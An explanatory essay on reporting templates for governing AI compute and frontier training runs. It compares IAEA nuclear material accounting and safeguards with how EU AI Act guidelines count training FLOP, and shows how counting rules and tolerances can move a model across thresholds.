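# Standardised reporting templates for governing AI compute and frontier training runs

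## How a standard form can govern people far away

A few companies train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres, buildings full of computer chips that government officials rarely enter. From outside, a building where thousands of chips train a new model looks much like one where the same chips answer customers' questions. Officials who want to know who is training large models, how large the models are and what tests they have passed must therefore rely on documents, so governments and outside researchers have written forms for AI developers and data-centre operators to fill in.

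A *reporting template* is a fixed set of fields, with units and counting rules, that many organisations fill in for a distant reader. Tax returns and customs declarations are examples. A template differs from a letter or an interview because every filer answers the same questions in a format set in advance.

### What a reporting template contains

A complete template has eight parts. The right-hand column below shows how an imaginary rule for AI developers might fill them.

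| Part | What it settles | Imaginary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filer | Who must report | Any company that trains AI models in the country |
| Trigger | What starts the duty | A training job of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations |
| Fields | What the filer must state | Operations, chips, dates, tests of the finished model |
| Units and counting rules | How to express and add up each quantity | Include failed jobs; leave out later use by customers |
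| Deadline | When the form is due | Sixty days after the job ends |
| Reader | Who receives it | A named office in a ministry |
| Check | What the reader can compare it with | Electricity bills and invoices, on request |
| Penalty | What follows a late, false or missing form | A fine |

Real forms often lack one or more of these. A voluntary questionnaire has no penalty, and many forms have no check. Without a check, the reader has only a *self-report*, which is information from the organisation being overseen that nobody else has yet examined. *Verification* means comparing a self-report with evidence that the reporter does not fully control.

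The counting rules can decide whether a company has to file at all. Suppose a company runs a job of 6 × 10^25 operations, the job fails, and the company restarts it from the beginning, using another 6 × 10^25. If failed jobs count, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the imaginary rule applies. If they do not, the company is well under the threshold and does not have to file anything with the ministry. The company does this calculation itself, usually before the ministry knows that the job took place.

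### The units of computation

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. Training repeatedly adjusts them in response to data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and the field calls the capacity to do that arithmetic *compute*.

The basic unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model. A computer that performed a billion operations a second would need more than 300 million years to reach 10^25.

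A *training run* is a continuous job that adjusts a model's parameters using data, and a *frontier training run* is one at or near the largest scale in use at the time. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

Inside a company, engineers are more likely to think in *chip-hours*. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so 10,000 chips working for thirty days make 7.2 million chip-hours. Chip-hours suit schedules and invoices, but a new chip does far more arithmetic in an hour than an old one. Analysts sometimes correct for this by converting a mixed stock of chips into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total performance. Chips also sit idle part of the time, waiting for data or for other chips. *Utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves, and converting chip-hours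 into FLOP requires a figure for it.

The boundaries of training are also unclear. After the main run, developers usually improve a model further, for example by training it on a narrower set of data or on people's ratings of its answers. The counting rules determine whether the total includes that later work.

### Why governments ask about compute

A form could cover inputs to AI other than compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs, data, algorithms and compute, and adds that all three depend on skilled people. Data and algorithms are awkward to report on a form because a company can copy them at almost no cost, many people can use them at once, and there is no obvious unit for measuring a firm's algorithms. Compute, by contrast, comes from chips that somebody had to buy, house and power.

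The paper, co-written by staff of OpenAI, which such forms would cover, gives four reasons why compute suits oversight. Large-scale training is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. Compute is excludable, because an owner or a state can keep someone away from a physical chip much more easily than from a file. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated, with a small number of firms dominating chip design, chip manufacture and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A reader of the forms could, in principle, use these few suppliers' sales records as a second source on who holds the chips.

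Forms depend most on quantifiability. The paper describes computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, which is somewhat optimistic. Measuring and reporting are fairly easy for a company that keeps good logs, but verification is harder because it has to be done by someone who does not own those logs.

Sastry and colleagues list compulsory reports from developers and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing) among several ways to give governments more visibility into AI, though not all of them endorse the whole list. They also describe drawbacks. Reports can leak commercial secrets, and some narrow systems may be dangerous despite using too little compute to reach a reporting threshold. Better algorithms also let developers get the same ability from less arithmetic, so a fixed threshold will in time miss models as capable as those it once covered. The paper recommends leaving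 small-scale computing alone and revisiting controls periodically. Thresholds have these problems because they use compute as a stand-in for what officials want to know, which is what a model can do. Officials ask about compute because it can be reported as a number.

### Forms make distant things comparable

It is still not obvious why a completed form should give anyone control over other people. Sociologists and historians of accounting examined this question in the 1980s and 1990s in relation to tax, factories and public works. Their work supports three claims: forms make distant things comparable, they change how the people who fill them in behave, and readers don't see anything the form has no field for.

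Comparability is the oldest of these ideas. In *Visualisation and Cognition*, the French sociologist Latour (1986) traced what sets modern scientific culture apart to what people do with their eyes, their hands and paper, rather than to grand causes such as the arrival of a more rational kind of mind. He called a record that can travel without changing, such as a map or a table, an *immutable mobile*. He called a place where such records accumulate and can be compared a *centre of calculation*. For example, a mapmaker in a capital city with charts from fifty ships can draw a coastline that no single captain has seen whole.

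A training run fills a hall with machinery for weeks or months and can't be brought to a distant official. A line that reads "2 × 10^26 operations, 100,000 chips, finished in March" can be sent anywhere unchanged, and the official can compare it with nine other lines. The sociologists Rose and Miller (1992), following Latour, argue in *Political Power beyond the State* that writing things down makes reality "stable, mobile, comparable, combinable", and that the people who hold the records gain power because they know about what they seek to govern.

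Robson (1992), in *Accounting numbers as "inscription"*, argues that accountants have kept refining records that are easy to move, stay unchanged and can be combined, because such records allow control over long distances. This explanation for the preference for numbers differs from the common defence of accounting, which is that its figures represent a business faithfully. If Robson is right, an office may find a fairly crude figure very useful, so the popularity of FLOP totals with regulators is weak evidence that they measure what matters.

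Sociologists call the comparison of different things by a common measure *commensuration*. They treat it as a form of power, because whoever chooses the measure also chooses which differences will show. For example, comparing the FLOP totals of a chatbot and a model that predicts the shapes of proteins might show that one used four times as much compute as the other, but not that they are different kinds of model.

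All this depends on filers counting in the same way. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) describes a dispute between two American agencies that counted differently. A 1936 law required the US Army Corps of Engineers to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. The Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether flood control or irrigation would bring the greater benefit, but each agency had its own method of counting benefits, and the two methods gave contradictory results. Congress sided with the Corps and President Roosevelt with the Bureau, and the public fight lasted more than ten years. Uniform methods came to seem the only way to avoid another such fight.

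Both agencies on the Kings River had numbers, but these did not settle their dispute. Drawing on cases like this, Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance", suited to audiences who do not know one another, and argues that strict rules of calculation grow out of distrust. The Corps spelled out its methods because electricity companies, railways and other agencies kept attacking its figures. For AI, this suggests that precise counting rules will appear where someone with a stake in the totals disputes them, and that the rules may stay vague where the only reader is friendly or has no time.

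### Forms change how the people who fill them in behave

A government that respects private property cannot run every firm, and mostly does not want to. Rose and Miller call the alternative governing at a distance. Authorities leave the firm, the hospital or the family formally free, but influence it through devices that Rose and Miller describe as humble and mundane, such as surveys, tables, methods of notation and training in how to keep accounts. The two argue that making people write things down and count them "is itself a kind of government of them". An organisation that must count something has to work out where it stands, compare that with where it ought to be, and find a way to get there.

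Their historical case is France under Louis XIV's minister Colbert. An ordinance of 1673 regulated how merchants kept their books, and accounting textbooks and teaching followed. Royal administrators in the provinces sent information to the centre, often through large enquiries. Slow travel and the need for local cooperation frustrated much of the scheme, but the part that dealt with merchants' own bookkeeping could work without any report reaching Paris.

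An AI developer under a reporting duty is in a similar position. To state the compute of each training run, it needs a log, a person responsible for the log and a definition of when a run begins. Managers who had no reason to add up the figures now see them. They may also start to plan around the threshold, a change in behaviour that the form's designers did not want.

Porter's account of tax returns describes this second kind of response. Tax accountants look for loopholes and stretch them, the authorities write more regulations to close them, and the accountants look for loopholes in those, so the code grows longer and more arcane. Porter does not conclude that strict rules are a mistake, because the alternatives have problems too. Many citizens would find reasons to pay little if a state asked them to contribute whatever seemed fair, and people would soon suspect experts of favouritism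 if it let them decide each person's bill. The same contest could develop over a compute threshold. A company might stop a run just below the threshold, or split one job into two and argue that they are separate. The regulator would then have to choose between a longer rulebook and more discretion for its officials.

Rose and Miller explicitly set aside explanation and causation to study how authorities have thought about their own power, so they offer no ordinary proof that forms change conduct. The accounting scholar Michael Power comes closer to describing an observable effect. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he traces the spread of auditing from company finances to medicine, teaching and the environment, and argues that organisations increasingly put their performance into a form that an auditor could examine. A summary of that research in the REF, Britain's periodic assessment of university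 research, goes further and describes organisations transforming themselves to become auditable by creating and expanding quantitative measures of performance. Universities write such summaries to demonstrate influence, so this one may be somewhat overstated.

*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) sets out three gaps that critics found in the argument. The original work drew heavily on Britain. It tended to pick cases where auditing had already taken hold, which makes the effect look more general than it may be. It also lacked a mechanism to explain why audit practices persist even where people doubt that they work. Power addresses this last criticism in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), with a model that starts from the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an outsider retrace what an organisation did. In the model, people who produce the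 trail day after day become disposed to go on producing it. That is plausible, and it fits the engineer who logs every run out of habit. But it does not correct for the selective choice of cases, so a fair test of the claim has to include forms that companies submitted and then forgot.

### What has no field drops out of sight

Comparison loses information, because a common measure works by ignoring whatever it does not measure. Company accounts are a well-studied example. American shareholders receive audited figures in standard categories, but Porter observes that legal accounts can still be thoroughly misleading. Experts know that many of the figures do not mean what they appear to mean. Auditors could add an opinion on whether the firm is sound, but they seldom do, because a negative opinion would harm the client and a positive one that proved wrong would bring lawsuits. Regulators also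 pressed for standard categories that could stand without comment.

Some leading American accountants fought uniform accounting rules in the 1920s and 1930s, arguing that figures alone are never informative enough and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. They largely lost, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, from dictating everything. The regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts that varied with the accountant, so they accepted a loss of information in return for uniformity.

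People sometimes neglect in their work what a form leaves out. Value-for-money audits of public bodies were supposed to examine outcomes and whether policies were effective, but according to the REF account of Power's research, in practice they tended to concentrate on measurable outputs and cost-efficiency. If an auditor cannot measure how well a school has educated its pupils but can count its lessons and spending, a head teacher who knows this has a reason to attend to those.

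A compute form has gaps of the same sort. Two training runs of equal size produce the same entry under "operations", even if one developer trained on chemistry papers and the other on cookery videos. Adding a field for the kind of data would close that gap. Other gaps are harder to close because there is no agreed unit for what the form leaves out. A model's tendency to deceive its users, for instance, has no equivalent of the FLOP, and an answer of "no" to a question about it may be based on a careful test, a careless one or a guess.

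Some omissions are deliberate and sensible. They protect personal privacy and trade secrets, both of which Sastry and colleagues say compute oversight puts at risk, and they keep the form short enough that busy people may fill it in properly. The risk that an omission will mislead depends largely on the reader. An experienced investor knows which lines of a balance sheet to distrust, but an official new to AI who sees only FLOP totals may not know what is missing.

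## Nuclear material accounts: a form backed by a balance and by inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, also does much of its work by reading forms. Unlike an official who reads FLOP totals, its inspectors can go to the plant, weigh a container and compare the result with what the government reported.

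The forms follow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries that joined it without nuclear weapons promised not to make any and to accept *safeguards*, the agency's term for its checks. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/153, is the template for the resulting comprehensive safeguards agreements. Each government must keep accounts of the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities and report them to the agency. In practice, plant operators do the counting and the government passes on the figures.

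### What a government files

The unit of reporting is the *material balance area*, a plant or part of a plant whose boundary is drawn so that operators can measure everything that crosses it and everything inside. A government can ask for a special area around a process step that involves trade secrets. The accounts then cover what enters and leaves that step without describing the step itself.

For each area, the government must send an *inventory change report* within 30 days of the end of the month, listing every receipt, shipment, loss or other change. The operator also takes stock of the material from time to time. Within 30 days of each stocktaking, the government must file a *physical inventory listing*, which lists every batch found, and a *material balance report*, which compares the stock with the books.

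*Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (IAEA, 2017), the model for a standard annex called Code 10, prescribes the layout, including the punctuation and how to distinguish the letter O from a zero. Every field has a three-digit label. Field 370 names the shipper, field 372 the receiver, and field 411 gives the type of change in two letters: RD for a receipt from elsewhere in the country, LN for material used up in nuclear reactions, LA for an accidental loss. A correction must cite the entry it corrects, which makes it hard to change an old figure unnoticed. A free-text field allows up to 2,000 characters for explanations that fit none of the codes.

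### Material unaccounted for

One equation ties the reports together. The IAEA's safeguards glossary writes it as

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the opening physical inventory, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the closing physical inventory. The first three terms give the *book inventory*, the amount that ought to be present. Subtracting what the operator actually found leaves the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF. Here is a year at an imaginary plant that makes plutonium fuel:

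| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory (PB) | 120.0 |
| Received (X) | 300.0 |
| Shipped or discarded (Y) | 291.0 |
| Book inventory (PB + X − Y) | 129.0 |
| Closing inventory, as measured (PE) | 127.5 |
| Material unaccounted for (MUF) | 1.5 |

Measurement error could easily explain the missing 1.5 kg of plutonium, because nobody can measure hundreds of kilograms of powder and scrap exactly. The glossary gives the expected measurement error for plutonium fuel fabrication as 0.5 per cent (one standard deviation), which is 1.5 kg for the 300 kg received. Statisticians typically treat a gap as significant only if it exceeds two or three standard deviations, which here means 3.0 or 4.5 kg.

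The gap is also well below the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The figure is partly a convention. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that critics think a weapon could need only an eighth to a half as much. If the lowest estimate is right, 1 kg is enough, and the imaginary plant could have lost enough plutonium for a bomb without failing the test.

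Large plants pose a harder problem, because measurement error grows with the amount handled while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the expected error is 1 per cent. If such a plant handles 800 kg between stocktakings, one standard deviation is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. A test set at two standard deviations would then catch a loss of 8 kg only about one time in six, assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Someone could therefore remove material, let the books show an unexplained loss and hope that it passes for error, which the glossary calls *diversion into MUF*. Analysts look for this by adding up the unexplained differences over several periods, since random errors tend to cancel out while steady theft accumulates. However, a badly calibrated instrument can produce the same drift.

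Plants that handle only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, do not have this difficulty. Their MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation.

### Why a false entry is hard to sustain

Plutonium disappears only through radioactive decay and nuclear reactions, and operators can calculate both losses. An operator who removes 8 kg must therefore either leave a gap in the balance or close it with a false figure, for example by overstating a shipment or claiming that the material is still in stock.

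An overstated shipment should conflict with the receiver's report. The agency matches shipments with receipts, both within and between countries, and sends governments the results twice a year. If the shipper declares 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, the 5 kg gap goes into the accounts as a *shipper/receiver difference*. This check works best when the two plants are in different countries, because a government that controls both could falsify both reports.

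Stock that exists only on paper is harder to find, as the books balance perfectly. Inspectors have to measure it themselves. INFCIRC/153 lets them do so, and also lets them take duplicate samples, check the calibration of the operator's instruments and, where the detailed arrangements allow it, attach seals and install their own equipment. They cannot measure everything, so they choose items at random. The glossary's formula for the size of the sample is

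n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, β the accepted chance of missing the diversion and D the number of items a thief would have to empty. Suppose a store declares 200 cans of 2 kg each. Taking 8 kg means emptying four of them. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors must check 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 88 cans. A more patient thief might take 40 grams from every can. Nearly any sample would then include a short can, but only a precise measurement would reveal the shortage. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks of many containers with careful checks of a few.

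Seals and cameras reduce the need to repeat this work. If a seal is intact, last year's measurement of the contents is still valid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty that borrows from the nuclear regime, cites more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in use around the world.

Under INFCIRC/153, the agency can act without proving that material was diverted. Its governing board only has to find that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, and Baker explains that such cases can go to the UN Security Council. In practice, the agency seems to reserve this step for serious cases with fairly clear evidence. The treaty specifies no penalty, so other governments decide what happens next.

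Soon after North Korea accepted safeguards, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The check on its declaration had worked, but the diplomacy that followed failed to stop North Korea from eventually leaving the treaty and building nuclear weapons.

A false declaration can still help inspectors. Baker argues that mandatory reports force a cheating state to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. An inspector would need to know about most of a country's sites to show that a national total is wrong, but one visit may be enough to show that the figure for a single site is wrong. A state's explanations can fail in the same way. Syria told the agency that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

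Baker found that in roughly fifty years no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. That may be because the accounts deter diversion, or because governments that wanted a bomb found it easier to work outside safeguarded plants. At least one government, Iraq's, considered both diverting material and working elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but dropped the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

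### Iraq and the sites missing from the form

Iraq concentrated its secret weapons programme in buildings that its reports left out, next to declared facilities that inspectors visited. The programme came close to success without the agency noticing, and outsiders discovered it only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

The material balance could not have revealed such a programme by itself, because a building without an account has no MUF. A secret plant need not leave a gap in other accounts either, because INFCIRC/153 starts full accounting only after mining and ore processing, and a government could supply the plant with uranium that had never entered the accounts. Routine inspections helped little because they gave access only to agreed points in declared plants. The template allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency had to consult the government concerned and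 rarely used them.

According to Baker, the negotiators chose this design because they tended to assume that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most countries could not build a complete fuel cycle alone. They also thought that governments would refuse wider access and that the agency had no good method for finding hidden sites. Some of these assumptions were reasonable at the time, but the agreements were difficult to change once the assumptions stopped being true.

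In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a reform intended to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. It led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a second template that governments can sign on top of the first. The protocol adds fields to the form for uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges (machines for enriching uranium), research that uses no nuclear material, and other buildings on nuclear sites. It also gives inspectors access to many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. With some qualifications, they can wipe surfaces at almost any location in the country and test the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium.

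This has helped, though the evidence is limited. Inspectors used these powers to find unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. Baker knows of no other state that pursued nuclear weapons while applying the protocol, and calls the protocol nearly untested against secret plants. Governments may also decline to sign it. In 2021, 132 countries had both agreements in force, and the agency was still evaluating 60 of them for undeclared activity.

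Inspectors also need to know where to look. Baker examined the four countries where the agency had investigated sites that turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq after its defeat, the Security Council had granted inspectors exceptional powers. The agency can largely check correctness itself, but for completeness it depends on outsiders who have no duty to share what they know.

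### What carries over to AI chips

Baker wrote the study with AI treaties in mind, mostly under a contract with OpenAI's policy research team. It describes a hypothetical agreement under which governments would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip. Inspectors would choose identifiers at random and ask the data centre to show them those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar register of chip owners and locations.

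Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are countable items, like fuel assemblies, and persist from one inspection to the next. The chips a company had last year, plus those it acquired, minus those it sold or scrapped, should equal the chips it has now, with no allowance for measurement error. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that an agreement has to specify which types of chip to track. It leaves consumer graphics chips out of its analysis without settling whether they could be used to break the rules.

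Finding undeclared chips would probably be harder than finding undeclared uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent of the particles that inspectors collect on cloths. Detecting undeclared material was the part of the nuclear system that failed in Iraq, and for chips it would probably depend heavily on commercial cloud and chip records as a second source.

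Baker concludes that the challenges of verification would become manageable if engineers developed secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and if governments started with a limited system that they could later strengthen. The nuclear precedent supports the second condition, since all its strongest systems replaced weaker ones. The first condition is less certain. Baker's approach needs mechanisms built into the chips, such as an activity log that reveals tampering, because counting the chips in a building does not show what they have computed.

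The analogy with nuclear material is weakest on physical evidence. A training run does not change the mass of the chips or leave a residue that shows whether it took 10^25 operations or 10^26. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces distinguishing permitted from prohibited computation. The run leaves only logs, which the developer controls, and the model's weights. Unlike plutonium, weights are not conserved, because a developer can copy them and still have the original. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

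The draft AI treaty would require owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity its inspectors could not establish, and inspectors or other approved methods would continually verify that the chips stayed off. A less drastic option is a balance in chip-hours, since a chip has only 24 hours in a day to divide among its declared uses. However, the company would still supply the description of each hour's work.

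## Counting the computation in a training run

Developers have to calculate the size of a training run from records, because it can't be measured directly once the run is finished. In the European Union (EU), the result determines which duties apply. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks. If training such a model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

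The Act contains no formula for counting computation, but an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives instructions. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to *cumulative training compute*. This includes compute used for the main run and for other work that improves the model before release, such as *fine-tuning* (further training on a narrower set of data) and generating *synthetic data* (training material that an AI model produces). The guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. For that threshold, developers count only the compute that directly changes the model's weights.

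### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers may choose their own method if they judge it accurate enough, and the annex describes two. The *hardware-based* method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average utilisation. If the developer mixes types of chip, H is a weighted average. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

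Suppose a developer runs 8,192 Nvidia H100 chips for thirty days, which is 2,592,000 seconds. The annex takes the peak speed of an H100 as 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is

8,192 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The number of chips and the hours come from logs, and the peak speed comes from a data sheet. Utilisation is the least certain term. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. If the developer above assumes 50 per cent instead of 40, the same run comes to 1.05 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold.

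A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. A chip typically does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally regardless of precision, so a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers must use the higher peak speed.

The *architecture-based* method starts from the model and its data:

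C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of *tokens* (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) used in training. Repeated text counts each time the model processes it. One of the annex's sample models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. The formula suits large *dense transformers*. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters to process every token.

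Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13 = 8.4 × 10^24 operations. This matches the total for the 8,192 chips, so both calculations could describe the same run.

Because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, training a small model can take more compute than training a large one. In the annex, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

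### Why the factor is six

Training on a token has two stages. In the first, the *forward pass*, the model processes the token and makes a prediction. This takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition.

In the *backward pass*, the computer works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because the computer has to trace the error back through each layer and also calculate a correction for each parameter. That adds four operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. Generating text takes only two because there is no backward pass.

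The factor of six is an approximation that leaves out *attention*, the part of a transformer that relates the tokens in a passage to one another. Attention takes more computation as the passage gets longer. Erben and colleagues calculated the effect of this omission for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a more detailed calculation.

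*Mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, can lead to a bigger error. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, putting the full number into the formula overstates the computation tenfold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters.

The guidelines ask developers to estimate computation before the main run begins. The architecture-based method can produce this estimate before any chip has started work, while the hardware-based method requires a forecast of utilisation at that stage. The hardware-based method reveals less about the model's design, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation. Its weakness is that it counts everything the chips did, including work that the rules exclude.

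### What counts and what does not

The general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of compute to include and exclude.

| Activity | Counts? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's weights | Yes | It contributes directly |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The discarded samples were needed to find the good ones |
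| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | None |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may look the same as other public data |
| Evaluations and *red-teaming* (simulated attacks) | No | They only diagnose |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Only people learn from them |
| Training a parent model used in *distillation* (teaching one model to imitate another) | No | None |
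| Training *reward models* (which score another model's answers) and other auxiliary models | No | None |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None |

Excluding evaluation fits the general rule, because evaluating a model does not make it more capable. Counting that work would also give developers a reason to test less. Excluding parent models and reward models is harder to reconcile with the rule, since a parent model plainly contributes to the abilities of the model that imitates it, and a reward model shapes what the model being trained learns. Leaving them out simplifies the count, but the total can then fall well short of the computation that went into a model.

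The examples don't include a main run that crashes and restarts from scratch. Since nothing from the abandoned attempt reaches the final model, a developer could reasonably leave its computation out of the count.

### One model through the rules

Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 14 trillion tokens used 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 16 per cent below the threshold. Suppose that 3 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, and that the developer generated them with a 400-billion-parameter model and kept them private.

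The cost of training on those tokens is already in the total. The cost of generating them is not. Generation needs only forward passes, so the factor is two:

2 × 4 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The cumulative total is then 1.08 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission. The result depends heavily on what happened to the synthetic data:

| Synthetic data | Generation | Cumulative total | Above 10^25? |
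|---|---|---|---|
| Private, every sample kept | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Publicly accessible | Not counted | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Private, nine samples in ten discarded | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.24 × 10^25 | Yes |

The finished model could be identical in the first two rows. The guidelines don't restrict who can make the data public, so a developer could in principle get back below the threshold by publishing its own dataset. That would give competitors 3 trillion free tokens, which may deter developers from doing it.

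The third row shows how much compute discarded samples can add. The guidelines use a similar example, in which a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. At that ratio, the developer's larger model must generate 30 trillion tokens to get 3 trillion usable ones, which takes nearly three times as much compute as training. Nobody can work out from the finished dataset how much the developer discarded, and the developer itself may not have kept a record.

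No row includes the compute used to train the larger model, because the guidelines exclude the training of parent models. If that model was dense and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the total in the first row. A developer that puts the larger model on the EU market has to notify the Commission about it separately. If the developer uses the model only in-house, that compute may not appear in any notification.

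### What a 30 per cent tolerance allows

An estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If the reported total is 1.08 × 10^25, the true figure could be from 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. Developers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

An estimate within the tolerance can also fall below the threshold when the true total is above it. If the true total is 1.08 × 10^25, an estimate of 8.4 × 10^24 is within the tolerance, since the true total is only 29 per cent more than the estimate. A developer that made this estimate in good faith would conclude that it had nothing to file. In general, if an estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

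A developer has to give its best estimate, and using the tolerance to report the lowest defensible figure would break the rule. But an official who sees 8.4 × 10^24 would find it hard to tell whether the developer estimated cautiously or chose the figure because it was low.

Whether 30 per cent is realistic depends on how accurate the methods are. Erben and colleagues used data from the research group Epoch AI to compare hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression between them had an R² of 0.897, where 1 is a perfect fit.

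It is easy to get a high R² when a sample contains both small and very large models. The value here shows that the two methods broadly agree on which models are large, but not that either method can place a model on the correct side of a threshold.

If the architecture-based figure is 8.4 × 10^24 and the hardware-based figure is higher by the average factor of 1.4, the hardware-based figure is 1.18 × 10^25. The choice of method can therefore move this model from below 10^25 to above it, and a developer may use either method.

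Both estimates could still be within the 30 per cent tolerance, provided they differ by a factor of no more than 1.86. The true total can be at most 1.3 times the lower estimate and must be at least 0.7 times the higher one, and 1.3 ÷ 0.7 is 1.86. The average gap is within this limit, but at a gap of 2.08, one standard deviation above the average, at least one estimate must be off by more than 30 per cent. The tolerance therefore seems achievable for a typical model whose developer keeps good records, but too tight for some others.

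Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than agreement with an exact count would be, but no exact count exists. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are approximations.

The study proposes requiring developers to report both estimates and comparing an average of the two with the threshold. Its main text recommends the *geometric mean* (the square root of the product), but its annex recommends the *harmonic mean*, which gives more weight to the lower figure. For 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.18 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 9.96 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, both just below the threshold. The ordinary average is 1.01 × 10^25, just above it.

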